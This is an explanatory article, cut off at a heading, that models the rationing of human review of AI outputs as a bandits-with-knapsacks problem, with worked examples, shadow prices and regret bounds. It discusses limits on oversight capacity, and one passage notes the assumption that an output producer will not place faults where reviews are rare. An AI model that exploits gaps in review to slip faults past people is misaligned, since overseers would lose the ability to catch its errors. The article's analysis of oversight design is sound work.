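# Rationing Human Review of AI Outputs: What Bandits with Knapsacks Predict

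## What is being rationed, and what is a bandit?

Human review of AI outputs means a person checks what an AI system has produced, such as a code change or a bug report, before anyone relies on it. AI systems now produce far more than people can check, so organisations that keep human review have to ration it by choosing which outputs to review and letting the rest through unread. A branch of mathematics called *bandits with knapsacks* studies decisions with the same structure, in which a learner finds out by trial which actions bring rewards, while each trial uses up part of a limited budget.

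The search for security holes in open-source software is one case with published figures. Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to scan other people's code, and by 2 November 2026 they had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the candidates they receive, judge whether each bug is real and how severe it is, and write a report for the software's maintainers. They had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about 17%, and confirmed 6,009 of those. Anthropic calls this human triage the "rate limiting step". The maintainers are short of time too. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some asked the company to report more slowly because they could not write patches fast enough.

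Each candidate here is an *output*, and a *review* is one human check of one output. A *fault* is an output that a careful and correct review would reject. In this programme that means a false alarm, and the firms found 367 of them, or 6% of what they reviewed. A *catch* is a fault that a reviewer finds and stops. (The programme is unusual in that its reviews also release true findings, which is much of their worth.)

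We can't extrapolate the 6% to the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed, because Anthropic puts critical and high-severity findings first. Before triage, the only severity rating is Claude's own, which is a rough guide. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 candidates that Claude had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real bugs, but that only 62.4% deserved either rating.

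"Severe ones first" is a handwritten rule. A *fixed sampling rate* is even simpler because it gives every output the same chance of review. *Learned routing* chooses what to review based on an output's features and the results of earlier reviews. For example, a hypothetical team's AI systems produce 10,000 outputs a day and its reviewers have time for 500, so the review budget B is 500 and the review rate b is 5%. The outputs come in three types, and all faults are equally severe.

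| Type | Outputs a day | Share with a fault | Faults | Catches at a fixed 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 2.0 |
| B | 1,600 | 4% | 64 | 3.2 |
| C | 400 | 20% | 80 | 4.0 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.84% | 184 | 9.2 |

If reviewers never miss a fault, the fixed rate catches about 9 of the 184 faults on an average day. Someone who knew the three fault rates would review all of type C, spend the remaining 100 reviews on type B, and catch 84. Learned routing starts without knowing the rates and has to use reviews to estimate them.

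### How scarce review is

Companies publish more about the volume of AI work than about the people who check it. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude had written most of it. Neither figure measures how many outputs need review. Agents also run jobs whose results nobody keeps, and Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. But Anthropic's figure is per engineer, so if engineers read each other's code, the amount each has to read has grown about as fast, unless something else does the reading. At Anthropic,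 an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company tested it on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on claude.ai.

Open-source projects let outsiders count reviews directly. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied pull requests, the proposed code changes that developers submit for approval, at 224 organisations with AI projects. From early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. The share of pull requests that got a human review held at about 80% where the researchers detected no AI use, but reviewers wrote only about half as many comments per thousand lines. Comment counts are an imperfect proxy for attention, since a careful reader may have nothing to add.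 The decline in review was clearer at 42 very busy accounts, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter. Their reviewed share fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% when counting only repositories that stayed active throughout.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. About 61% got no review of any kind, and a human took part in reviewing only 16%. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's, which does not suggest that they neglected machine-written code in particular. The content of the reviews did differ. Commands to a coding agent, such as an order to fix a failed test, made up 26% of the human comments on agents' work and under 2% of those on people's work.

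Some developers would remove human review entirely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), an interview study, quotes an instruction that StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Reviewing everything has drawbacks too. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action, and that oversight is only nominal when users have too little visibility or control. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include among the failures of these systems oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene. A developer who rejects both extremes has to decide what share of outputs people will review, and then which ones.

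### Why more reviewers only postpone the shortfall

An organisation could try to hire its way out. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that hiring buys less time than one would expect. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a year, L the reviewer time that each one takes, and C the reviewer time available, which fatigue can lower. Proper review of everything requires V × L ≤ C. Now let the load V × L grow at a compound rate g, while capacity grows by the same amount each year, a fraction a of its starting level. If capacity starts at s times the load, the load overtakes it at the time t* for which

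(1 + g)^t* = s(1 + a t*).

With g above zero this moment always comes, since an exponential curve eventually passes any straight line. Taking logarithms gives

t* = [ln s + ln(1 + a t*)] / ln(1 + g).

The time until an office runs short of capacity depends only logarithmically on its initial slack and pace of hiring, but it is divided by the growth rate of the load, so halving that rate roughly doubles the time left. If the load grows by 30% a year and an office starts with 50% more capacity than it needs, it runs short after about a year and a half without hiring. Adding a tenth of its original capacity every year extends that by about ten months. Naito calculates that, at the same growth rate and with no further hiring, doubling capacity at the outset adds 2.6 years and permanently cutting the load by 95% adds 11.4.

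If the invented team's outputs grew 30% a year and it added no reviewers, its review rate would fall from 5% to 1.3% in five years.

The mathematics is elementary, so any doubt must be about the premises. If review capacity compounds at least as fast as the load, the shortfall never arrives. AI tools might achieve that if they kept making reviewers faster, but Naito assumes that they raise throughput by a bounded factor. Naito also calls the capacity constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and confines the argument to high-stakes fields where anyone may submit, such as patent examination and peer review. A company that runs its own agents can slow them down, so its shortfall is partly a choice, though the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that companies are choosing not to slow them.

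Naito proposes capping what enters review, using countable features such as length and number of claims. The cap avoids judging content because an AI judge can be wrong and a human judge would use up the hours the cap is meant to protect. Learned routing can also be wrong, since a program that picks outputs for review can pick badly. But where nobody caps the flow, reviewers see a shrinking share of the outputs, and the choice of which ones they see matters more every year.

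### The multi-armed bandit

A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines, each with a different unknown payout rate, and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. Each available action is called an *arm*. Pulling an arm shows the gambler only what that arm paid, not what the others would have paid. *ParetoBandit* (2026), which treats choosing a language model for each incoming prompt as a bandit problem, calls this *bandit feedback*. A weather forecaster, by contrast, finds out whether it rained regardless of the forecast.

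In the review problem the arms are "review" and "skip", and the team learns whether an output had a fault only if it reviews that output. If the team stops reviewing type A because it looks clean, it will not learn from its reviews that type A has become worse.

The central conflict is between *exploitation*, pulling the arm that looks best so far, and *exploration*, pulling another arm to learn more about it. Too little exploration can leave the gambler stuck on a mediocre arm after an unlucky start, while too much wastes pulls on arms that are clearly poor.

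Most practical problems also have a *context*, meaning whatever the learner can observe before it acts. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes the contextual version as repeated rounds in which the learner observes a context, selects an action and receives feedback for that action alone. In review, the context may include the task type, the user, the model version or an automatic monitor's score. For the invented team, it is just the type (A, B or C).

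Theorists grade a learner by its *regret*, which is the value that a stated benchmark policy would have obtained minus the value that the learner obtained. If the benchmark is the person who knows the three fault rates and catches 84 faults a day, the fixed rate, which catches 9.2, has a regret of about 75 catches after one day and about 2,240 after thirty. Its regret keeps growing by the same amount each day. When a learner gradually finds the right choices, its regret grows more and more slowly, so its average daily loss shrinks towards zero. Bandit theorems typically guarantee this, but low regret is a sign of good performance only if the benchmark policy is itself good.

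A widely used family of algorithms handles exploration with an *upper confidence bound*, which is an arm's average payoff so far plus a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks as the arm is pulled more. The algorithm always pulls the arm with the highest bound, which may be one with a high average payoff or one it has rarely tried. If the arm is good, the pull yields a good payoff, and if it is bad, the new evidence lowers its bound until the algorithm eventually switches to another arm. Researchers call this principle optimism.

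For an illustration, suppose that a reviewer takes one output at a time from any of three queues, one for each type, and treat each queue as an arm. The textbook margin is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of reviews so far and n the number spent on that queue. After 100 reviews the record might be:

| Queue | Reviews | Faults found | Average | Margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
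| B | 30 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A reviewer who used only the averages would stay with B forever, since B's average can fall but never return to zero. But C has the highest fault rate, 20%, and a queue with that rate still produces ten clean outputs in a row about one time in nine. The algorithm sends the next review to C and keeps choosing C while its upper confidence bound is the highest. After about thirty more reviews of C, if one in five finds a fault, the bounds of B and C are level and B gets another review. Because faults are rare, the margins in the table are much larger than the averages, so the algorithm keeps trying all three queues for a long time.

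### What a budget changes

In an ordinary bandit, again with "review" and "skip" as the two arms, the best policy is to review all 10,000 outputs, because a skip earns nothing and a review earns either a catch or nothing. That policy is useless to a team with only 500 reviews, which would review the first 500 outputs of the day and let the other 9,500 through. If the types arrive in random order, the team would catch 9.2 faults on average, the same as with the fixed rate.

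The model therefore has to count each review against a budget. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) uses a suitable setup, in which a fallback action yields no reward and uses no capacity, the other actions draw on a limited capacity, and total use may never exceed a fixed amount. Here the fallback is to skip the review. Under such a limit, reviewing one output means giving up the best later use of that review. Whether a 4% chance of a fault is worth a review then depends on what is still to come and how many reviews are left. Bandits with knapsacks, named after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size, include this trade-off in the learning problem.

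The gap between 9 and 84 catches a day leaves a lot of room for learning. But the fixed rate has advantages that the catch count doesn't measure. It needs no training period, and it covers every type in proportion. A random sample also supports simple statistics. For audits of whether developers understand their own AI-written work, Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 45 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure when 5% of the work would fail. The question is whether learned routing still beats a fixed rate once we count the reviews used for learning, and which assumptions that result depends on. It may depend on fault rates staying constant while the learner estimates them, unused reviews remaining available for later, nobody placing faults where reviews are rare, and reviewers judging correctly.

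## How does rationing review become a bandit problem with a budget?

Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Bandits with Knapsacks*, gave the first general model of a learner whose experiments use up a scarce resource. One of their examples is a shop with B items to sell and T customers who arrive one at a time. The shop doesn't know what people will pay, so it has to try prices. Each offer uses up a customer, whether or not they buy, and a sale brings in money but also uses up an item.

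A bandits-with-knapsacks (BwK) problem has T rounds, a fixed set of arms and d resources, each with its own budget. In each round the learner picks one arm, then observes a reward between 0 and 1 and how much of each resource the arm consumed. The reward and consumption are drawn independently each round from the arm's distribution, which is fixed and initially unknown to the learner. The process stops after round T, or earlier if total consumption of any resource exceeds its budget. The goal is to maximize the expected total reward before the process stops.

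By convention, time is one of the d resources, with a budget of T and one unit consumed per round. The model also includes a *null arm*, which gives no reward and consumes only time, so the learner can let a round pass. The stopping rule makes little difference. A learner could instead avoid any arm that might exceed a budget, and Badanidiyuru and colleagues note that this changes each budget by at most one unit.

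### Reviews as purchases

For the invented team, each output is a round, so T is 10,000 for one day. "Skip" is the null arm, and "review" uses one unit of the review budget B, which is 500. The review budget is the only resource besides time, but *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) points out that even this small case has the complications of a budget.

The reward of a review is the severity of the fault if the reviewer catches one, and zero otherwise. Its expected value is

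v = s × p × q,

where s is the severity, p the chance that the output has a fault, and q the chance that the reviewer finds a fault that is there. In the shared example all faults are equally severe and reviewers miss nothing, so s and q are both 1 and v is just the fault rate. (If severities differ, dividing them all by the largest keeps rewards between 0 and 1 without changing any decision.)

*Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks for a Conversion Model* (Li and Stoltz, 2022) studies rewards of this kind for a bank that offers discounts on loans. The bank knows what each loan would be worth at a given discount but has to learn how likely a customer is to accept. It learns only from customers to whom it makes an offer, much as the team learns only from outputs it reviews. But a refused offer costs the bank nothing, while a review that finds nothing still uses up part of the review budget. *Reoptimization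 Algorithms for Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Xu, 2026) is closer to the review problem in this respect, because the learner knows in advance exactly what each action will consume and only the rewards are uncertain.

People who design oversight for AI agents describe the problem in similar terms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls escalation to a human a "budgeted online decision". In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) treats approving risky agent actions as resource allocation, in which the escalation rule uses up a finite supply of human attention.

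The basic model would not help the team much, because it has no contexts. Without a way to tell outputs apart, no timing of the reviews beats the fixed rate's 9.2 catches. *Resourceful Contextual Bandits* (Badanidiyuru, Langford and Slivkins, 2014) adds contexts to the model. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an arm to every context. With three types and two arms, there are 2³ = 8 policies, such as "review type C and skip the rest". The paper's motivating example is an advertisement whose budget covers a single click. It is better to hold the ad back for a user with a strong interest than to show it to the first user who might like it.

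In practice there are more than three types of context, so a learner usually needs an assumption that links them. Agrawal and Devanur (2015), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, assume that expected rewards and consumption are linear in the context. Li and Stoltz use a logistic curve, which suits a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a reviewer finds a fault.

### The best policy when the fault rates are known

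Suppose first that the team knows every fault rate. Let Nᵢ be the number of outputs of type i in a day, vᵢ the expected value of reviewing one of them, and xᵢ the share of them that the team reviews. The best policy solves a linear program:

maximise Σ Nᵢ vᵢ xᵢ

subject to Σ Nᵢ xᵢ ≤ B and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every type.

The program replaces random arrivals with their averages and requires the policy to stay within budget only on average. Neither simplification can lower the program's value, so that value is an upper limit on any real policy's expected reward. Badanidiyuru and colleagues proved this for the original model. *Optimal Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks under Realizability via Regression Oracles* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) uses the contextual version, where the limit also holds for policies that adapt to the full history so far.

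To solve the program, charge a price μ for each review and give credit at the same price for the whole budget. This produces the Lagrangian:

L(x, μ) = Σ Nᵢ vᵢ xᵢ + μ(B − Σ Nᵢ xᵢ) = μB + Σ Nᵢ xᵢ (vᵢ − μ).

On the right-hand side, the best choice for one type no longer depends on the choices for the others. The budget now acts through μ, a threshold on the value of a single review. For a given μ, it is best to review all of a type if vᵢ is above μ and none of it if vᵢ is below μ. If the two are equal, the share reviewed makes no difference to L.

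The remaining task is to find the right price. Putting the best choices back into L gives

g(μ) = μB + Σ Nᵢ max(vᵢ − μ, 0).

For any price μ of zero or more, g(μ) is an upper bound on the value of every policy that stays within the budget, because the term μ(B − Σ Nᵢ xᵢ) is never negative for such a policy. The minimum of g is therefore the tightest of these bounds, and by the duality theorem of linear programming, the best policy within the budget attains it. The slope of g is B minus the number of outputs worth more than μ, so g falls while more than B outputs are worth the price and rises once fewer are. It reaches its minimum at the price where demand for reviews drops to the supply. Economists call this price the *shadow price*. It equals the value that one extra review would add, as long as a slightly larger budget leaves the price unchanged.

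*Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) treats a rescaled Lagrangian as a game. One player picks arms to maximize the payoff, and the other picks resources to minimize it. The second player does best by picking whichever resource the first is overusing. When neither player can gain by changing strategy, the first player's mix of arms solves the linear program.

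### Solving the shared example

With 500 reviews, the shadow price is 0.04. Any price between 0.005 and 0.04 is too low, because reviewing any of the 2,000 outputs of types B and C is worth more than that. Any price above 0.04 is too high, because at most the 400 outputs of type C would be reviewed, leaving some reviews unused. This explains the allocation that catches 84 faults. Type C is above the threshold, so all its outputs are reviewed, while type A is below it and gets no reviews. Type B is exactly at the threshold and gets the remaining 100 reviews, enough for one in sixteen of its outputs.

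As a check, g(0.04) = 0.04 × 500 + 400 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 20 + 64 = 84, so no policy that has to rely on the types can catch more than 84 faults on average. 100 faults still get through each day, 60 in type B and all 40 in type A.

Larger budgets change the comparison with a fixed sampling rate:

| Reviews a day | Catches, fixed rate | Catches, best policy | Difference | Ratio | Value of one more review |
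|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.2 | 84 | 74.8 | 9.1 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 36.8 | 144 | 107.2 | 3.9 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 92 | 159 | 67 | 1.7 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 184 | 184 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With 5,000 reviews, the best policy covers all of B and C and uses the other 3,000 reviews on type A, where they catch only 15 faults. Its advantage has shrunk from a factor of nine to less than two. The difference in catches, however, grows until the budget covers B and C completely, and shrinks only after that. Good routing can still add 67 catches a day for a team that can review half its outputs, compared with 75 for a team that can review one in twenty.

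The shadow price also measures the value of extra reviews, which can be far below the average value of the existing ones. The 500 reviews catch an average of 0.168 faults each. Another 100 reviews would catch only 4 more faults, rather than the roughly 17 that this average predicts, because they would all go to type B. Agrawal, Devanur and Li (2015), in *An efficient algorithm for contextual bandits with knapsacks*, prove that extra budget never adds more per unit than the existing budget yields on average.

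The price stays at 0.04 for any budget between 400 and 2,000 reviews, so the team can misjudge its capacity somewhat and still apply the right threshold. At exactly 400 or 2,000 reviews, there is no single price, because an extra review would add a different amount of value than losing one would remove. Xu excludes these cases by assuming that the price is unique and strictly positive.

### Keeping to the budget during the day

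The mix of output types varies from day to day. Suppose the type of each output is random and the team reviews every C and a random one in sixteen of the Bs. The number of reviews it wants each day then has a standard deviation of about 22. On busy days the team runs out of reviews early and the last outputs go unread, and on quiet days some reviews are left over. As a result, the team makes about one and a half fewer catches a day on average.

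The team can avoid most of this loss by continually recalculating. Xu's algorithm solves the linear program again in every round, using the remaining capacity divided by the number of remaining rounds. If the team has used 270 reviews by the middle of the day instead of the expected 250, it has 230 left for 5,000 outputs. About 200 of those outputs will be type C, which leaves 30 reviews for about 800 type B outputs. The team should then review about 4% of the remaining Bs instead of 6%. The threshold stays at 0.04 throughout.

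### Why the benchmark is a mixture

In an ordinary bandit problem, someone who knows all the payoffs always plays the best arm. With a budget, the best single arm can be a poor benchmark. Of the team's eight fixed rules, "review C only" is the best and catches 80. "Review B and C" would need 2,000 reviews for the whole day, so the budget runs out after a quarter of the day, with 36 catches. But if the team applies "B and C" to a random sixteenth of its outputs and "C only" to the rest, it uses 500 reviews on average, and the mixture's value in the linear program is 84 catches. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal mixture with no more arms than resources, counting time as a resource. Here the arms are rules and the resources are time and reviews, so two rules are enough.

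Mixing gains only four extra catches here, but it matters more when there are several budgets. In an example from the same paper, there are d resources with B units each and d arms, and each pull of an arm gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of that arm's own resource. A learner that takes turns among the arms collects a total reward of dB, compared with B for a learner that stays with one arm. This is why theorists usually measure learners against the best fixed *distribution* over arms or policies. A stronger benchmark is the best dynamic policy, which may change its choices as budgets run down. Immorlica and colleagues note that when outcome distributions are stable, results against the best fixed distribution extend almost automatically to the best dynamic policy.

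Separate pools of reviewers count as separate resources, each with its own shadow price. Suppose the team's 500 reviews consist of 250 by security specialists, who find every fault, and 250 by generalists, who find every fault in type B but only half of those in type C. An output goes to the pool where its expected value exceeds the price by the most, or to neither if its value is below the price in both. The best plan gives the specialists 250 outputs of type C and gives the generalists the other 150 plus 100 of type B, for 69 catches a day. An extra generalist review is worth 0.04 catches. An extra specialist review is worth 0.14, because the specialist replaces a generalist on a type C output, which adds 0.10, and the generalist moves to a type B output, which adds 0.04. If the team can hire only one person, it should hire a specialist unless a specialist review costs more than three and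 a half times as much as a generalist review.

### What counts as value

The policy above ranks the types as if all faults were equally harmful. Suppose instead that type A consists of changes to a payment system, where a fault does fifty times as much harm as elsewhere. A review of type A is then worth 50 × 0.005 = 0.25, compared with 0.20 for type C, so all 500 reviews should go to type A. They catch only 2.5 faults a day, but those have a weighted value of 125. The policy that maximizes the number of faults caught finds 84 and scores 84, which is less than the 107 scored by the fixed 5% rate. Type A overtakes B when its faults are more than eight times as severe, and C when they are more than forty times as severe.

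Review time can also change the order of the types. If a review of type i uses cᵢ units of reviewer time, the threshold rule becomes "review if vᵢ exceeds μcᵢ", which ranks types by value per unit of time. If a type C output took six times as long to check as a type B output, B would rank above C despite its much lower fault rate.

A team may also want accurate estimates rather than the most catches. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide human checks among AI tasks to make the resulting estimates as accurate as possible, and they distinguish this from BwK, which maximises total reward. Their rule gives each task checks in proportion to √(wA/c), where w is the task's importance, c is the cost of a check, and A is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions don't explain. If the invented team wanted the most precise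 estimate of its overall fault rate and had no AI predictions to help, the rule would assign about 272 reviews to type A, 151 to B and 77 to C, and these would catch about 23 faults. More than half the reviews would go to type A, which gets none when the aim is to maximise catches.

### Values seen before or after the choice

The linear program is older than bandits and involves no learning on its own. In *online packing* problems, items also arrive one at a time and use up a limited capacity, but the learner sees what each option would yield before it chooses, so it is uncertain only about what will arrive later. In BwK, the learner sees the yield of only the arm it picked, after picking it.

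In the shared example, a team that could see the faults before choosing what to review would need only 184 reviews to catch all 184 faults, while a team that knows only the fault rate of each type catches 84 with 500 reviews.

A monitor's score is visible in advance, so it is part of the context, but the team still has to learn how often outputs with a given score have faults. The score alone therefore doesn't turn review into a packing problem. Han and colleagues also describe an intermediate problem, in which the learner finds out after each decision what all the actions would have yielded. Review would come closer to that if skipped faults always showed up later, for example as crashes, but only some do, often long after the decision.

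### What the model takes for granted

The number 84 and the guarantees for learners that try to approach it depend on four assumptions that may not hold for a real review team.

The first assumption is that distributions don't change over time. Under it, type C has a fault rate of 20% every day, but a new version of the AI system could change that rate overnight.

The model also has one budget for the whole period. In Xu's version, capacity is never replenished, and the learner may use it at any time. Over thirty days the team would have 15,000 reviews to use in any pattern, including none on Monday and 1,000 on Tuesday, but human reviewers can't save Monday's unused hours for Tuesday.

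The model assumes that labels, the reviewers' verdicts, are prompt and correct. The learner sees the reward before the next round begins, but in practice a difficult review may take days. The factor q accounts for faults that reviewers miss. If q is constant for each type, the learner doesn't need to know it separately, because the record of catches already reflects p × q. This fails if reviewers miss more faults as they tire, or if they reject faultless outputs.

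Finally, the model draws each output independently of what the team has reviewed before. The best policy never reviews type A, and the model assumes that whoever or whatever produces the outputs won't take advantage of this.

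## How much does it cost to learn where the faults are?

To learn the three fault rates, the team in the shared example has to spend some reviews on outputs that the best policy would skip. If the fault rates stay constant, the team eventually makes up for this loss, and learned routing then stays ahead of the fixed rate. Published regret bounds, applied to the example, put that point anywhere between six hours and two million years after the start, while a direct calculation puts it on the first day.

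### One algorithm, step by step

Agrawal and Devanur describe each output by m numbers, its *features*, and assume that the expected value of a review is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. In the shared example, m is 3. Type A outputs have the features (1, 0, 0), type B (0, 1, 0) and type C (0, 0, 1), so the weights are the three fault rates.

For each new output, the algorithm first computes a *confidence set*, which contains all the weights that are still plausible given the reviews so far. At its centre is the least-squares estimate μ̂. The set consists of every weight vector μ for which

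‖μ − μ̂‖_M ≤ √(m ln((d + tmd)/δ)) + √m.

Here t is the number of outputs so far, d is the number of resources besides time, and δ is the accepted risk that the set misses the true weights. The matrix M records how often the algorithm has tried each feature, so the set is narrower where there is more evidence. With three separate types, the formula gives each type a margin equal to the right-hand side divided by √(1 + n), where n is the number of reviews of that type.

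The *optimistic value* is the highest value of a review that the confidence set allows. Suppose that on the first day the team reviews 200 outputs of type A and 200 of type B, and finds one fault in A and eight in B. With δ at 5%, both margins are then 0.57, so the optimistic values are 0.57 for A and 0.61 for B. The algorithm can barely distinguish the two types, although B had eight times as many faults.

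The algorithm then reviews the output if its optimistic value is higher than a price for using the budget. If the cost of a review is also uncertain, the algorithm multiplies the price by the lowest plausible cost. The price is Zθ, where Z is a fixed scale and θ moves between 0 and 1. After each output, θ rises if the algorithm used more than the average budget per output, B/T, and falls if it used less. A review exceeds the team's average of 0.05 by 0.95 and a skip falls short of it by 0.05, so nineteen skips offset one review. The process ends when the budget or the outputs run out.

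Let OPT be the value of the linear program over all T outputs. The shadow price can be as high as OPT/B, the average value of a review, so the scale Z must be at least that large or the price might never reach the right level. But regret grows with Z, so Z should not be much larger than OPT/B + 1.

### The guarantee and its budget condition

With probability 1 − δ, the regret of this algorithm is at most of the order

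(OPT/B + 1) m √T

up to logarithmic factors, provided that B exceeds mT^(3/4). Agrawal and Devanur cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can achieve a better order than m√T in the worst case, so a cleverer algorithm would not change the growth rate.

For the team, OPT/B is 84/500 = 0.168 and B is 0.05T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the budget condition becomes 0.05T > 3T^(3/4), so the guarantee doesn't apply until T exceeds 60⁴, or about 13 million outputs, which the team takes three and a half years to produce. The regret bound is 3.5√T, while the best policy's advantage over the fixed rate is 74.8 catches a day, or 0.00748T over T outputs. The advantage exceeds the bound after about 220,000 outputs, or 22 days, so the guarantee would be useful from then on if the budget condition were already met.

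Both numbers are too rough to use as forecasts. If we restore the logarithms and set δ to 5%, the 22 days become 23 years, and the theorem's unstated constant could change the result again.

The budget condition comes entirely from the choice of Z. The algorithm doesn't know OPT, so it spends the first T₀ = √T outputs on pure exploration, always trying the arm it is least certain about, and estimates OPT from the results. The estimate is off by about m/√T₀ per output. Over all T outputs this adds up to mT/√T₀, or mT^(3/4), and the resulting Z is good enough only if that error is smaller than B. With 13 million outputs, the exploration uses only about 3,600 of them.

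The team can skip the warm-up in the review problem. A review uses one unit of budget and catches at most one fault, so OPT/B can't be more than 1, and Z = 1 always meets the requirement. Agrawal and Devanur prove the same regret bound, without any condition on the budget, for a learner that has a suitable Z from the start. The three and a half years then no longer apply. They would apply again if reviews took unknown and varying amounts of reviewer time, because OPT/B would then have no obvious upper limit.

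### Guarantees for smaller budgets

For such general problems, Agrawal and Devanur left open whether a budget of order m√T would be enough. Later algorithms have largely closed the gap.

The policy of Li and Stoltz doesn't need Z. In every round it solves the linear program directly, using upper confidence estimates in place of the unknown probabilities, and its regret is of order (OPT/B)√T. A learner can't lose more than OPT, so this bound becomes informative once B is larger than about √T. The invented team reaches that point after 400 outputs, in less than an hour. The policy also works for the linear model, but solving the program requires a finite list of contexts.

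Han and colleagues relaxed the linear model instead. Their algorithm works with any *regression oracle*, meaning a prediction method whose total squared error stays within a known limit. Their main result requires a budget proportional to T, which a constant 5% review rate provides. For smaller budgets they add a warm-up stage, and in the linear case the T^(3/4) condition applies again.

Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues (2023), in *Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness*, lowered the required budget to √T, up to logarithms. Their method requires knowing in advance how far below the budget some policy could stay. Guo and Liu (2025), in *On Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks in Small Budget Regime*, removed the need for that knowledge. They mention content moderation with few queries to human experts as an application, which is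 close to the review problem.

Guo and Liu's algorithm keeps a *virtual queue* Q, a running total of review use above the budgeted rate. Each output adds what it consumed minus B/T, and Q never falls below zero. The algorithm reviews an output if its optimistic value exceeds the threshold Q/V, where V = (B/T)√T. For the team over thirty days, V is about 27, so each review raises the threshold by 0.035 and each skip lowers it by about 0.002. Being one review ahead of schedule is enough to bring the threshold close to its correct value of 0.04.

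The regret is again of order √T if some policy stays clearly within the budget, as skipping everything does. In tests on search-ranking data with 5,000 rounds and budgets of 100, 600 and 1,000, this algorithm did better than those of Han and colleagues and of Chzhen and colleagues at every budget, with a large lead at 100. *On Preference-based Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks* (Liu, 2025) proves that a budget of order √T is also enough when the learner receives only preferences between options instead of scores.

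### Why worst-case bounds overstate the cost

A √T bound has to hold even for the worst-case fault rates. Suppose two types have fault rates that differ by Δ, and the result of a single review has variance σ². It takes roughly σ²/Δ² reviews to find out which type is worse. Each review that goes to the wrong type in the meantime loses Δ catches, so the total loss is about σ²/Δ. This loss grows as the rates get closer, but a team with n reviews in total can't lose more than nΔ. The loss is greatest, at about σ√n, when Δ is about σ/√n. Rates of 0.5%, 4% and 20% differ by much more than σ/√n.

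The margins in Agrawal and Devanur's algorithm also have to be wide enough for any reward between 0 and 1, whose variance can be as high as 0.25. When the fault rate is 0.5%, the variance is only 0.005. The algorithm would need about 68,000 reviews of type A, more than four months of the entire review budget, to shrink its margin for type A to 0.035, the difference between A and B.

The answer is very different under a bound that depends on the total reward. For problems without contexts, *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2020) gives the best possible worst-case regret as √(K × OPT) + OPT√(K/B), where K is the number of arms. This is small when rewards are rare. If the team treats its eight fixed rules as arms, and we again ignore constants and logarithms, its advantage exceeds this bound after about 2,400 outputs, or six hours.

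We can also calculate directly how many reviews it takes to rank the types. The table shows how often the type with the higher fault rate also has more faults in the sample when the team reviews the same number of outputs of each type.

| Reviews of each type | B has more faults than A | C has more faults than B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 59% | 95% |
| 50 | 80% | 99% |
| 100 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 99% | over 99.9% |

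Reviewing 200 outputs from each of two types is enough to tell a 0.5% fault rate from a 4% rate with 99% reliability. The team could spend its first day reviewing 200 outputs of type A, 200 of B and 100 of C. It would catch about 29 faults that day, 55 fewer than with the best policy but three times as many as with the fixed rate. From the second day on, it would almost always catch about 84 a day.

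Mistakes that are hard to rule out tend to lose few catches. If the team confuses A with B, it sends 100 reviews a day to the wrong type and loses 3.5 catches. If it puts B ahead of C, it uses all 500 reviews on B and loses 64 catches, but 50 reviews of each type will usually prevent that mistake.

A team that already samples at a fixed rate may not need a training period. After three days at 5%, it has reviewed about 1,200 outputs of type A, 240 of B and 60 of C, which is usually enough to rank the three types.

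This calculation assumes an easier case than most real ones. The team already knows which three types matter and needs to learn only their order. It also has to learn the fault rates only once, whereas a team whose rates drift has to keep using part of its review budget to re-estimate them.

### When regret grows only logarithmically

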